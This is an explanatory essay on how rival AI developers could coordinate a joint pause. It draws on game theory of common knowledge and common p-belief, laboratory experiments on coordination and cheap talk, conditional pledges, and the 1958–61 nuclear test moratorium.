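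Both companies would do better if they could bind themselves in advance, Alder to pause if it found danger and Birch to pause if it received the first message. When the danger was real, they would then pause together 95 percent of the time. Alder would get 3.8 on average and Birch 3.95, compared with 2 each in a race. Morris and Shin trace the failure to a combination of two things: the players can't commit themselves beforehand, and each would rather the other took the risk of acting alone.

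Delays can do as much damage as lost messages. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, retold here with Alder and Birch, an undated message is certain to arrive but is equally likely to take no time or a full day. If Birch plans to stop five days after receiving it, then five days after sending it Alder sees only an even chance that Birch has stopped. That isn't enough, so Alder waits for a sixth day. But if Alder plans to stop six days after sending it, then five days after receiving it Birch sees only an even chance that Alder has stopped, so Birch waits for a sixth day too. Alder then needs a seventh. No pair of plans works, so neither company ever stops. Dating the message would solve the problem, because both would know by the next day that it must have arrived.

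### Common p-belief

The electronic mail game shows that having many levels of knowledge can be no better than having none. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers a better measure of closeness to common knowledge, which keeps all the levels but weakens each one. A fact is common *p*-belief when everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on without end. In standard models, common knowledge corresponds to *p* = 1.

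As with common knowledge, one can test for common *p*-belief by looking for a certain kind of event instead of checking each level. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief exactly when some *p*-evident event has happened that makes everyone think the fact at least *p* likely. A strictly public event is *p*-evident with *p* = 1, but an event that people might miss can still be *p*-evident for a lower *p*.

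Monderer and Samet's main result concerns plans that each party would strictly prefer to follow if the others did and the payoffs were common knowledge. Such a plan still works under common *p*-belief if *p* is close enough to 1. For companies that are themselves sure of the danger, *p* is close enough if it is at least the required confidence. That confidence is 2/3 for Alder and Birch, so they can pause together if the danger is common *p*-belief between them with *p* at least 2/3.

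One announcement can achieve this. Suppose an independent institute runs the test instead of Alder and makes one announcement if it finds danger. Each company has a 0.95 chance of hearing it, independently of the other, and nobody confirms receipt. A company that hears the announcement knows the danger is real and is 95 percent sure its rival has heard too. The event "both companies heard" is therefore 0.95-evident, and when it happens the danger is common 0.95-belief. If each company plans to pause on hearing the news, a company that has heard expects a payoff of 3.8 from pausing and 2.95 from racing.

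| | One announcement | Endless confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a message gets through | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Levels of mutual knowledge | One, if both hear | 19 on average |
| Highest *p* at which the danger is common *p*-belief | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Chance of a joint pause if the danger is real | Up to 90% | 0 |

The announcement makes a pause possible but does not guarantee it. Alder needs to be only 67 percent sure that Birch will pause, so it can pause even if it thinks there is nearly a 30 percent chance that Birch would hear the news and race anyway. With more rivals, a company can tolerate less distrust. In a group of nine companies, one that hears the announcement is only 66 percent sure that the other eight have all heard it, just below the 67 percent it needs.

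Confirmations do less harm if everyone knows when they will end. Suppose the companies agree that their computers will exchange no more than a fixed number of messages. Whoever sends the last one expects no reply, so silence doesn't lower the sender's 95 percent confidence that it arrived. The companies can then pause together if all the messages get through. Each extra confirmation still makes the pause less likely. When the danger is real, all the messages get through 95 percent of the time with one message, 90 percent with two, and 36 percent with twenty.

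Better private information can also prevent a pause that would be possible without it. Suppose nobody runs a test, and it is common knowledge that both companies put the chance of danger at 90 percent. They can pause together, because each is 90 percent sure that the danger is real and expects the other to pause. Now suppose Alder tests the models privately and the computers start exchanging confirmations. If Birch receives nothing, it lowers its estimate of the danger to 31 percent and races. From there, the pause unravels by the same argument as before. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which more information lowers the degree of common belief.

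Morris also shows why checking one chain of beliefs at a time isn't enough. Alder might think it likely that Birch sees the danger, Birch might think it likely that Alder thinks so, and so on up the levels. All these beliefs can be strong almost all the time without the danger ever being common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half. Common *p*-belief requires confidence in several facts at once, and doubts about separate facts add up. Birch could be two-thirds sure of each of two things and only one-third sure that both are true.

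The abstract of Morris's *Faulty Communication* (2002) extends the failure in the electronic mail game to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Companies that talk only in pairs or small groups could face the same failure.

### Why one half matters

The unravelling happens only if the required confidence is above about one half. In step 3, Alder was still 49 percent sure its message had arrived. If the required confidence were 2/9, as in the earlier example where a joint pause was worth 10, Alder could pause without waiting for a confirmation. Birch, on receiving the first message, could count on Alder to pause and would do the same. Making it less attractive to race alone also lowers the required confidence, which would fall to 1/3 if a lone racer got 0 instead of 3.

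Morris and Shin report a general result of this kind for two parties who start from the same prior probabilities. Suppose the chance that there is no danger is δ. For any *p* below one half, the danger is common *p*-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*)

This holds however badly the parties communicate. If the chance of danger is 90 percent (δ = 0.1), the danger is common 2/9-belief at least 86 percent of the time. The guarantee weakens as *p* approaches one half, falling to 45 percent at *p* = 0.45, and above one half there is none. Besides discouraging cheating, inspections and penalties can therefore make a pause much less dependent on good communication if they bring the required confidence well below one half.

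### When each side judges the danger for itself

In the electronic mail game, one company learns the truth and tries to pass it on. More often, each company would make its own estimate of the danger, and the estimates would differ slightly. Economists call this a global game, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analyzed such games in 1993, and Morris and Shin note that the private errors have the same implications as the chain of confirmations.

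Suppose a joint pause is worth *v* to each company, where *v* is higher the more dangerous the models are. If the other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence is 2/(*v* − 1), which is 2/3 when *v* is 4 and 1/2 when *v* is 5. When *v* is below 3, racing is better whatever the rival does.

Suppose each company measures *v* privately, with an error of at most 0.1 in either direction, and Alder's measurement is 4. Alder knows that *v* is at least 3.9. Birch may have measured as little as 3.8, so Alder can be sure only that Birch knows *v* is at least 3.7. Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge lowers the figure by another 0.2. At the sixth level it is 2.9, which is low enough that racing is better whatever the rival does.

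That remote possibility is enough to prevent the pause. A company that measures less than 3 will race. A company that measures exactly 3 would pause only if it were certain that its rival would too, and there is roughly an even chance that the rival measured less, so it races. A company that measures slightly more than 3 then races because its rival may have measured 3 or less. The range of measurements at which companies race keeps growing in this way until it reaches 5, where an even chance of the rival pausing is enough for a company to pause. Two companies that both measure about 4 will therefore race, although both are sure that a joint pause would be better. More accurate instruments wouldn't change this. With errors of at most 0.01, the companies would have 50 levels of knowledge instead of five and would still race.

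Private errors in measuring *v* push companies toward the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to pause or race. That choice is racing at *v* = 4 and pausing above 5. If some extreme level of danger would make a company pause even alone, the same reasoning extends downward from that level until every company that measures *v* above 5 pauses.

A single measurement that both companies read together would avoid the problem, even if it were ten times less accurate. Suppose it came out at 4, with an error of up to 1. The companies would be less sure how dangerous the models were, but both would know they had seen the same number, so a joint pause would again be possible.

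### Stopping together is easier than slowing down together

Common *p*-belief can support a choice between a few options, such as pausing or racing. Morris and Shin show that it may not support a choice from a continuous range. In their example, the two generals, now at peace, want to meet on a long street. The street has an open-air bar at one end, which they prefer in dry weather, and an indoor restaurant at the other, which they prefer when it rains. One general lives there and sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast, which I'll assume is correct 95 percent of the time.

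Each general does best by standing at the average of the places where the other might be. Because the forecasts are faulty, the local general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots can be only 90 percent as far apart as the visitor's, and vice versa. Both conditions hold only if both distances are zero, so the generals meet at the same spot whatever the weather. A better forecast would not change this unless it were perfect.

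Two developers might each try to match the other's pace while also slowing down in proportion to the danger. Small doubts about what the other had seen could then pull each toward the other's average pace, until neither responded to the danger at all. A rule with only two settings, stop or continue, can still work despite doubts of that size.

### Is common knowledge the wrong target?

A sceptic might object that nobody ever has common knowledge in the strict sense, because anyone who doubts even slightly that a fact is common knowledge lacks common knowledge of it, and one can always doubt whether somebody else was paying attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a more careful version of this argument by the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Alice and Bob are looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimeters tall, and it seems to be common knowledge between them that the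 mast is taller than 100 centimeters. But eyesight is imprecise, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimeters tall to Bob. If it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 centimeters tall to Alice, and so on down to 100.

Another philosopher, Daniel Immerman, replies that the chain breaks wherever people know there is a gap. If Alice and Bob knew that no mast was between 100 and 300 centimeters tall, they would never consider 299. This reply seems to work better for a commitment that a developer has either signed or not than for one based on a danger score, which can take any value and so lets the chain continue down the scale.

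Even if Lederman is right, a joint pause may be possible, because it doesn't require certainty. The announcement that each company hears 95 percent of the time doesn't create common knowledge, but it is enough if the companies require a confidence of 2/3. The objection does rule out using common knowledge as a pass-or-fail test for an arrangement. It is more useful to compare the degree of common belief that an arrangement creates with the confidence that the parties require.

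Lederman also argues that people can coordinate without common knowledge, because they have no common belief that everyone is perfectly rational. The electronic mail game supports this. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch's managers may pause after the first message, without working through the argument about confirmations. If Alder puts the chance of this at 35 percent or more, it can pause after receiving one confirmation. Even if Birch's managers do work through the argument, they can then pause after receiving two messages, provided they are confident that Alder puts the chance that high. This stops the unravelling. The companies no longer need common knowledge of the danger, but they still need a shared expectation about how each will respond to the messages.

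### People who reason only a few steps

Rubinstein himself thought his result clashed with intuition. Most people who had exchanged 17 confirmations would surely go ahead, and people don't usually reason by the mathematical induction that rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two lines of work that support this intuition. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that if sending or reading messages takes effort, long chains of confirmations either don't occur or go unread. Cédric Paternotte used common *p*-belief to argue that a few exchanges are enough for coordination.

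But limited reasoning doesn't remove the problem at the start of the chain. A manager who sends a warning, hears nothing back and wonders whether it arrived has already reached step 3. If both companies follow the argument only as far as step 4, they no longer need endless confirmations. Alder will pause after one confirmation and Birch after two messages.

This works only if each company expects the other to stop at about the same point. If Alder suspects that Birch's analysts will insist on a third message, Alder has to race after its first confirmation. Governments and large companies employ people to think through what their rivals will do, so they may carry this reasoning further than two friends arranging dinner would. A single announcement demands much less, because a company only has to hear it, believe that its rival probably heard it too, and expect the rival to act on it.

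## What experiments on coordination have found

In theory, two rational companies can exchange nineteen confirmations and still race, while one public announcement may be enough to stop them both. Since about 1990, economists and psychologists have tested whether real people behave this way. They pay volunteers to play games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too, and they vary what the players know about one another. The volunteers usually cooperate more after a public announcement than after private messages, but the difference ranges from very large to almost nothing, and in one experiment private messages produced more cooperation.

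### A messenger and a loudspeaker

One of the largest effects comes from Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, they ran four experiments on 1,033 people. Online participants played a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making the buns. Working together paid more when hot dogs were selling at a high price, but only if both players chose it. The researchers varied how news of a high price arrived. In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas gives the approximate results, shown here from the baker's side:

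| What the baker knows | Share who try to work together |
|---|---|
| The price is high, but the butcher may not have heard | 15% |
| The butcher has heard too, but doesn't know that the baker has | 50% |
| The butcher has heard, and knows that the baker has | 50% |
| A loudspeaker has told everyone | 85% |

Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, gave similar figures of about 10 percent, just under half, and about 90 percent in a 2016 lecture, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

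The 50 percent in the second row is odd, because a baker who tries to cooperate there will usually end up alone. The butcher knows the price but can't tell whether the baker does, which is the position in the first row, where only about 15 percent of people try to cooperate. In the third row, the butcher is in the second-row position, so the baker has about an even chance of finding a partner. Players who knew one more fact about their partner were much more willing to take the risk, even when the partner was still very likely to stay away.

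De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, reviewed this and later work and concluded that people are highly sensitive to whether knowledge is common. Some of the follow-up experiments concern feelings rather than choices. In one, participants who sang an Adele song in front of judges on a video feed were embarrassed, but much more so when they believed the judges knew the singer could see them.

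### Treating a few levels as if they were all

People may respond strongly to a loudspeaker announcement and still misjudge how much they know without one. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet tested this with 802 people in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020). Participants played colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, each knowing only their own arrival time. The two want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Each player loses a cent or two from a $10 bonus if both go to the same place, and as much as $9.21 if they go to different places.

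A player who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may be arriving at 9:00, so the office looks safer. A player who arrives at 8:40 then has to worry that the colleague arrived at 8:50 and reasoned this way. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival, back to the first bus, as it did to each confirmation in the electronic mail game. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both go to the office every day, which would leave each of them with $9.80 after ten rounds.

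The 680 online players kept $2.36 on average, and more than half lost their whole bonus. About 90 percent of players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, compared with about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Nearly half the pairs in which somebody arrived at 8:50 ended up in different places. Experience didn't help much. Some players became more cautious after a mismatch, but this only moved later mismatches to earlier arrival times.

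Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked whether it would be common knowledge, for a player arriving at 8:10, that both players had arrived before nine. 89 percent said yes, but the correct answer is no, because such a player can count on only four levels of mutual knowledge. Some of them probably took "common knowledge" in its everyday sense of something well known. The researchers also asked, without using the term, what arrival time would be safe for going to the canteen if the two players could agree on one in advance. Fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there is no such time.

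Going to the canteen at 8:10 was still a sensible choice. Nearly everyone who arrived at 8:20 went there, and a player who went to the office while their colleague was in the canteen also incurred the full penalty. Most of the losses came from arrivals around 8:50, when players had to guess whether their colleague would choose the canteen or the office. Agreeing on a cutoff time for going to the canteen would have reduced the guessing but not removed the mismatches, since two colleagues could still arrive on opposite sides of it.

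People usually recognize when an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5 percent of viewers agreed that each guard knew that the other knew, however many times the phrase was repeated. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 percent still agreed. The gap was smaller in a companion study, where 60 people read stories instead. There, 63 percent agreed when the event was public, and 23 percent agreed when one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge. A minority therefore assumed that others knew things they had no reason to know. An executive who makes the same mistake might pause development in the belief that a rival had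 understood the commitment.

### Groups, and advice on what to do

The butcher and the baker had only each other to worry about. Economists study larger groups with the weak-link game, in which the least cooperative player decides how well everyone does. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and a player's earnings are

6 + lowest number in the group − (own number − lowest number)

Each player earns 13 if everyone picks 7, and 7 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 earns only 1 if anyone else picks 1. A pause that any single company can wreck has the same structure.

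John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the first thorough experiment on this game in 1990. *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) summarizes the 1990 results. Large groups that played repeatedly always moved down to the lowest number. Pairs who stayed together learned to pick 7. Players whom the experimenters re-paired every round did slightly better than the large groups but never settled on a number.

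The payoffs explain much of the effect of group size. A player choosing between 1 and 7 does at least as well on average by picking 7 if the chance that nobody else picks 1 is at least one half. That requires being 50 percent sure of one partner in a pair, but about 95 percent sure of each of the other players in a group of fourteen, if they choose independently.

Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) tested whether advice could help large groups coordinate. Players who had finished the game left written advice for the next generation. Some newcomers received advice privately, while others received a sheet with everyone's advice and knew that all the players had the same sheet. In a third version, the experimenter also read the advice aloud. Groups reached the best outcome only when they heard the advice read aloud. Groups that read identical sheets in silence ended up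 at the worst outcome.

Everyone knew that everyone had an identical sheet, which should have created common knowledge, but a player could still wonder whether the others had read theirs or paid attention. In a large group, a little doubt about each person adds up. The content of the advice also mattered. After seeing their own group fail, many players told their successors to pick the safe low number.

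Reading a recommendation aloud didn't always get players to coordinate. In 2010, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit advised groups of five to pick the highest number. When they reshuffled the groups each round, the recommendation failed both when read aloud and when handed out on paper. Players in these groups settled on the highest number only when a publicly announced bonus made success more valuable. Groups that stayed together generally succeeded without any advice. In a stag hunt run by Bangun and colleagues in 2006, a recommendation that was almost common knowledge was enough for players to coordinate.

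Devetag and colleagues ran an experiment with ninety students in Rome. They expected cooperation to rise with each added level of knowledge. The students played thirteen rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round, and from the fourth round most of them were advised to pick 7.

| Treatment | Students | How the advice arrived | Pairs in which both picked 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | It didn't | 13.8% |
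| First-order mutual knowledge | 30 | On each player's own screen | 27.3% |
| Second-order mutual knowledge | 26 | On screen, then partners sent it to each other and confirmed reading it | 52% |
| Common knowledge | 18 | The experimenter read it aloud | 28.8% |

Making the advice common knowledge by reading it aloud worked no better than showing it to each student privately, and much worse than having students exchange messages. Repetition may partly explain the advantage of messages, because they appeared before every round and the experimenter read the advice aloud only once. But the gap was already present in the fourth round, immediately after the reading, when 80 percent of the students who exchanged messages picked 7, compared with 60 percent of those who heard the advice.

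The messages also differed from the reading in who seemed to be speaking. Students saw on screen that their partner "is sending you this message", and the message recommended picking 7. Every student had to press "send" to continue, so the message was no evidence of the partner's intentions, but it may well have felt like a promise. The students who heard the experimenter knew only what the experimenter wanted. If this explanation is right, the experiment is weak evidence against common knowledge and better evidence that people want to hear from the person they depend on. Each treatment also had only two or three sessions, and students in a session influenced one another over ten rounds, so chance could account for more of the gap than the reported significance tests suggest.

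### Promises between players

In a study published in 1992, Russell Cooper and three other economists tested whether messages of intent help players coordinate in a stag hunt. The safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing to a player who made it alone, so it had the higher expected payoff only if a player was more than 80 percent confident that the partner would make it too. Without messages, experienced players almost never cooperated. When one player could first make a nonbinding announcement of their choice, both took the risk 53 percent of the time. When both could make one, the figure rose to 91 percent.

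Two-way messages sometimes work worse than one-way messages. In an earlier experiment, Cooper's group used a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. The players coordinated 48 percent of the time without messages and 95 percent of the time when one player made an announcement. When both made announcements, they coordinated only 55 percent of the time, because each tended to announce the outcome they preferred. Two developers who both wanted a pause but disagreed about its terms might do better if one proposed terms and the other accepted.

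The 91 percent figure is probably too optimistic for rivals. In Cooper's stag hunt, a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by lying, since the safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did. But Alder and Birch can each gain from a false promise to pause. In a public goods game, three players each received a private hint about how much contributions were worth and could gain by exaggerating it to the others. Their messages were mostly truthful and influenced contributions. When the experimenters raised the reward for exaggerating, players told the truth less often and gained less from talking.

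### Public and private measurements

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) found much less difference between public and private information than the butcher and baker experiments suggest. Its game imitates an attack on a currency. Traders who expect a devaluation sell, and enough selling can force a devaluation that the central bank would otherwise have avoided (Heinemann, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*). Players chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions, everyone saw the same number describing how favorable conditions were. In others, each player saw the number with a small error of their own.

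According to the theory of global games, players should be more cautious when each has a private estimate that contains some error, as Alder and Birch were when they measured the danger separately. In the laboratory, this effect was small. Players who all saw the same number took the risk under somewhat less favorable conditions, closer to the choice that would have been best for all of them. Heinemann and colleagues also found behavior about equally predictable with shared and private numbers, although in theory a shared number allows several outcomes and should make behavior harder to predict.

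The contrast is probably due mostly to what players could assume about one another. A baker with private knowledge had no reason to think that the butcher had heard anything. In the currency game, players with private numbers knew that everyone else had a number close to their own, and over many rounds they could learn when the others took the risk. They could therefore be fairly confident of what the group would do, even without common knowledge of the exact conditions. A public announcement makes the most difference when private information leaves people very unsure of what others will do.

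*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies, with 5,580 participants in total, that directly examined the role of confidence. In the first study, 2,252 people in groups of six each received 30 cents and chose whether to keep it or give it all to the group. The researchers doubled the gifts and divided the total equally. In some conditions, the gifts were lost if the number of people who gave fell below a threshold. Without a threshold, 50 percent gave. When participants knew the threshold but others might not, 69 percent gave. When everyone knew the threshold and knew that the others did, 76 percent gave.

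The gap was only seven percentage points, though it depended on the threshold. When success required four of the six to give, there was no gap. When it required all six, 78 percent gave with common knowledge and 65 percent without it. In groups of six drawn at random from these people, all six would give about 23 percent of the time with common knowledge and 8 percent without it, so most groups would fail even with the announcement.

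Players who expected more of the others to give were much more likely to give too. Once Deutchman and colleagues controlled for these expectations, common knowledge of the threshold no longer affected giving, as one would expect if common knowledge works by raising confidence that others will give. However, players in the first study stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

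### When nobody knows where the danger line is

All these players knew, or could closely estimate, what cooperation required. But countries trying to avoid a climate catastrophe don't know exactly how much warming would trigger one, and developers don't know which AI capability would be the first to get out of control. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in 2012 with groups of ten students. Each student had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could pay any number of them into a common fund. Every chip in the fund returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the fund fell short of the threshold for catastrophe, each student lost €15. Before paying, the students proposed a group target and pledged amounts, but the pledges weren't binding.

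In one version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If the other nine players each pay 15, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by giving up chips worth €6 to complete the total. If the others pay nothing, paying is pointless. This is an assurance game, and a target of 15 chips each is an obvious way to solve it.

In another version, the students knew only that the line was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. This uncertainty turned the game from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once the fund holds more than 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. With the 5-cent return, a student who contributes a €1 chip gets 20 cents of benefit. Each student therefore does better by keeping the expensive chips, even though each one contributed would bring the ten students €2 in total.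 If everyone keeps them, the fund can't rise above 100, catastrophe is certain, and even the cheap chips aren't worth contributing.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this and similar experiments, reports that groups coordinate effectively when they know the threshold, but that coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when they don't. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do had no such effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

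More common knowledge couldn't have helped these groups, because everyone already knew the range and knew that the others knew it. They needed a narrower range. With these payoffs, an extra chip is worth its cost to the person who pays it only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, so a range of 145 to 155 would be narrow enough, but 140 to 160 would not. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found a cutoff of this kind, with groups often avoiding catastrophe when the uncertainty was small and almost never when it was large. Research that halves the uncertainty may therefore change nothing if the range is still too wide.

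*Threshold uncertainty* cites evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold contribute more than groups facing none. Deutchman and colleagues found the same. When everyone knew that a threshold existed but nobody knew what it was, 73 percent gave, almost as many as when everyone knew it. Cooperation may have held up in their experiment because players had to give everything or nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could hold back one chip at a time, and each chip seemed to make little difference.

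Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, compared groups whose contributions added up with groups in which only the lowest contribution counted. Not knowing the threshold they had to reach hurt the second kind of group more, because the other members couldn't make up for one low contributor. A pause that requires every leading developer to stop is closer to the second case.

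Players reach a threshold more often when they can investigate where it is, and more often still when they can see whether their partner has investigated. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players acquire private signals about where the threshold was, which raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting players also see whether their partner had acquired a signal raised it by another 11 points, mainly because both partners acquired one and then coordinated well.

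### From the laboratory to companies and states

Unlike historians, experimenters can hold the payoffs fixed and change only who knows what. When cooperation rises from 15 to 85 percent because a loudspeaker replaces a messenger, the players' interests can't explain the increase. This is good evidence that willing people sometimes fail to cooperate only because they are unsure of one another.

The experimenters knew their players were in an assurance game because they set the payoffs and explained them to everyone, but people dispute whether rival AI developers are in one. The loudspeaker announcements were also always true, and nobody suspected otherwise, whereas a chief executive who announces a willingness to pause is more like a player with something to gain.

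The stakes in these experiments were small. Deutchman's participants risked 30 cents, and the students in Rome took home €13.50 on average. It isn't clear whether larger stakes would increase or reduce cooperation. The groups of five cooperated more when the reward for success was bigger. But a company that pauses alone might lose its whole business, and the more a party stands to lose by cooperating alone, the more confident it must be that the others will cooperate too. A government might also refuse to risk national security at odds that a student would accept for a small sum.

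Bolander and colleagues offer a little evidence on whether professionals would reason more carefully than online volunteers, because 80 of their players were students on a university course about AI and systems of interacting agents. These students lost an average of 83 cents a round, compared with $1.59 for the online players, although the students were playing for imaginary money. They still went to the canteen when they arrived early and to the office when they arrived late, and few if any adopted the one plan that would have protected them. Training seems to make people better at the game without making them reason as the theory assumes.

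Coordination may be harder in the laboratory than in the real world in one respect, because many of the players were strangers who met once. The leading developers, like the American and Chinese governments, deal with the same few rivals year after year, which makes them more like the fixed pairs who learned to pick 7. But while a student decides alone and in a minute, a company's decision passes through executives, a board and investors. Any of them may reverse it, so a rival has to be confident in all of them.

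For these reasons, nobody should read the percentages as forecasts.

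## Public statements and conditional pledges

A public statement easily meets the first two of Lewis's conditions. If Alder's chief executive says at a televised press conference that Alder will stop training larger models if Birch does, Birch's managers hear about it within the hour, and Alder's managers know that they will. It becomes common knowledge, or close to it, that Alder made the statement. The third condition is harder to meet, because one sentence doesn't specify which models count as larger, how long the pause would last or who decides whether Birch has stopped. A large audience means that more people will notice a broken promise, but it doesn't make the speaker sincere.

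### When a promise carries no information

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither lowers the sender's payoff nor binds the sender. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that cheap talk can be useless even between players who would both gain by cooperating. In his example, two players promise each other to take a risk, and then each chooses whether to take it or play safe. They get 9 each if both take the risk and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8.

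A player who means to keep the promise wants the other to believe it, because that brings 9 instead of 0. A player who means to play safe instead also wants to be believed, because that brings 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of player make the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it. Alder and Birch's assurance game has the same structure, since Birch gains by being believed even if it plans to race.

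The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discussed this argument in *Cheap Talk* (1996). They call a promise self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. Birch's promise is self-committing but not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but still expected talk to help a good deal in such games.

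The disagreement depends on whether Birch expects Alder to believe its promise. If it does, Birch has no reason to lie, because it would do better by keeping the promise. Aumann's worry applies when Birch doubts that Alder will believe it. Birch then races as a precaution but makes the promise anyway, since the promise might work and has no downside. Talk should therefore help rivals more if they already half trust each other.

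Alder's problem gets worse if it isn't sure which game Birch is playing. Suppose there is an even chance that Birch would be tempted to break a promise to pause because it would get 5 by racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Birch would promise to pause whether or not it was tempted, so hearing the promise leaves Alder only 50 percent confident that Birch isn't tempted, short of the two-thirds it needs. If half of tempted companies would refuse to make a promise they meant to break, hearing one would raise Alder's confidence to exactly two-thirds (0.5 out of 0.75).

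A penalty for breaking promises can help in another way, provided somebody can see the breach. Suppose a public breach would lose Birch customers and staff worth *c*. If Alder pauses, a tempted Birch now gets 5 − *c* by racing and 4 by pausing, so it keeps its word if *c* is above 1. To stop an insincere Birch from promising, *c* would have to be above 3, because otherwise racing after a successful lie would still beat the joint race, which is worth 2. A penalty between 1 and 3 can therefore make a tempted Birch keep its promise without stopping an insincere Birch from making one.

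In Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), nearly every country prefers mutual restraint, but each fears a small chance that the other would arm regardless. That fear can spread until both are certain to arm. Costless talk can make an arms race very unlikely if the chance of meeting a country that always arms is small enough.

### Pledges that wait for each other

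A conditional pledge protects its maker from pausing alone. In its strongest form, it works like the assurance contracts used on crowdfunding sites, where backers pay only if the total reaches a target. For example, Alder and Birch could each lodge a binding pledge with a trusted third party, and both pauses would begin on the day the second pledge arrives.

| | Birch signs | Birch doesn't sign |
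|---|---|---|
| Alder signs | Both pause: 4 each | Both race: 2 each |
| Alder doesn't sign | Both race: 2 each | Both race: 2 each |

Alder never loses by signing, so it doesn't need any confidence that Birch will sign. The contract works even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that refuses to sign gets 2 from a joint race instead of 5 from racing alone.

Pledges that companies merely announce have no third party and no starting date. If Alder and Birch each pledge to pause if the other pauses, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. The problem is worse if each promises to stop only after the other has verifiably stopped, because then neither can stop first. The companies could solve this by setting a starting date, or by making each pledge depend on the other company signing rather than pausing.

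Alder could also pause first for a short trial period. In the assurance game, pausing alone for a year lowers Alder's payoff by 2 compared with racing, while pausing alone for a week lowers it by about 0.04. If Birch then joins for the rest of the year, Alder gains nearly 2, so the trial is worthwhile if there is even a 2 percent chance that Birch will follow. This assumes that Birch's one-week lead doesn't become permanent, a less safe assumption when AI systems speed up AI research.

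The pledge must also specify who else has to stop. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, which has still not happened. Naming every rival protects each signatory from pausing while another developer or state continues, but it gives every named party a veto. A vaguer phrase such as "other leading developers" avoids the veto by letting the pledger decide whether the condition is met, but rivals can't be sure how it will decide.

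### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so a halt would have suited Moscow whether or not it was sincere. Washington treated the offer as propaganda, much as Aumann's argument would suggest.

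President Eisenhower made a better-designed offer in August, a day after scientists from both blocs finished a report in Geneva on how monitoring stations could detect tests. The United States would stop testing for one year from October 31, when treaty talks were due to open, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made a similar offer. Setting a date meant that neither side had to stop first, but it also gave both a reason to rush through as many tests as they could before then.

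The Soviet Union then exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its promise not to test, but he held off testing anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. If the United States had followed a strict rule of resuming tests after the first violation, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

No inspectors checked compliance with the moratorium. Each side relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout, which could detect large explosions but might miss small ones underground. The two sides also hadn't fully agreed on what counted as a test. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium, and American officials decided that these were not weapons tests.

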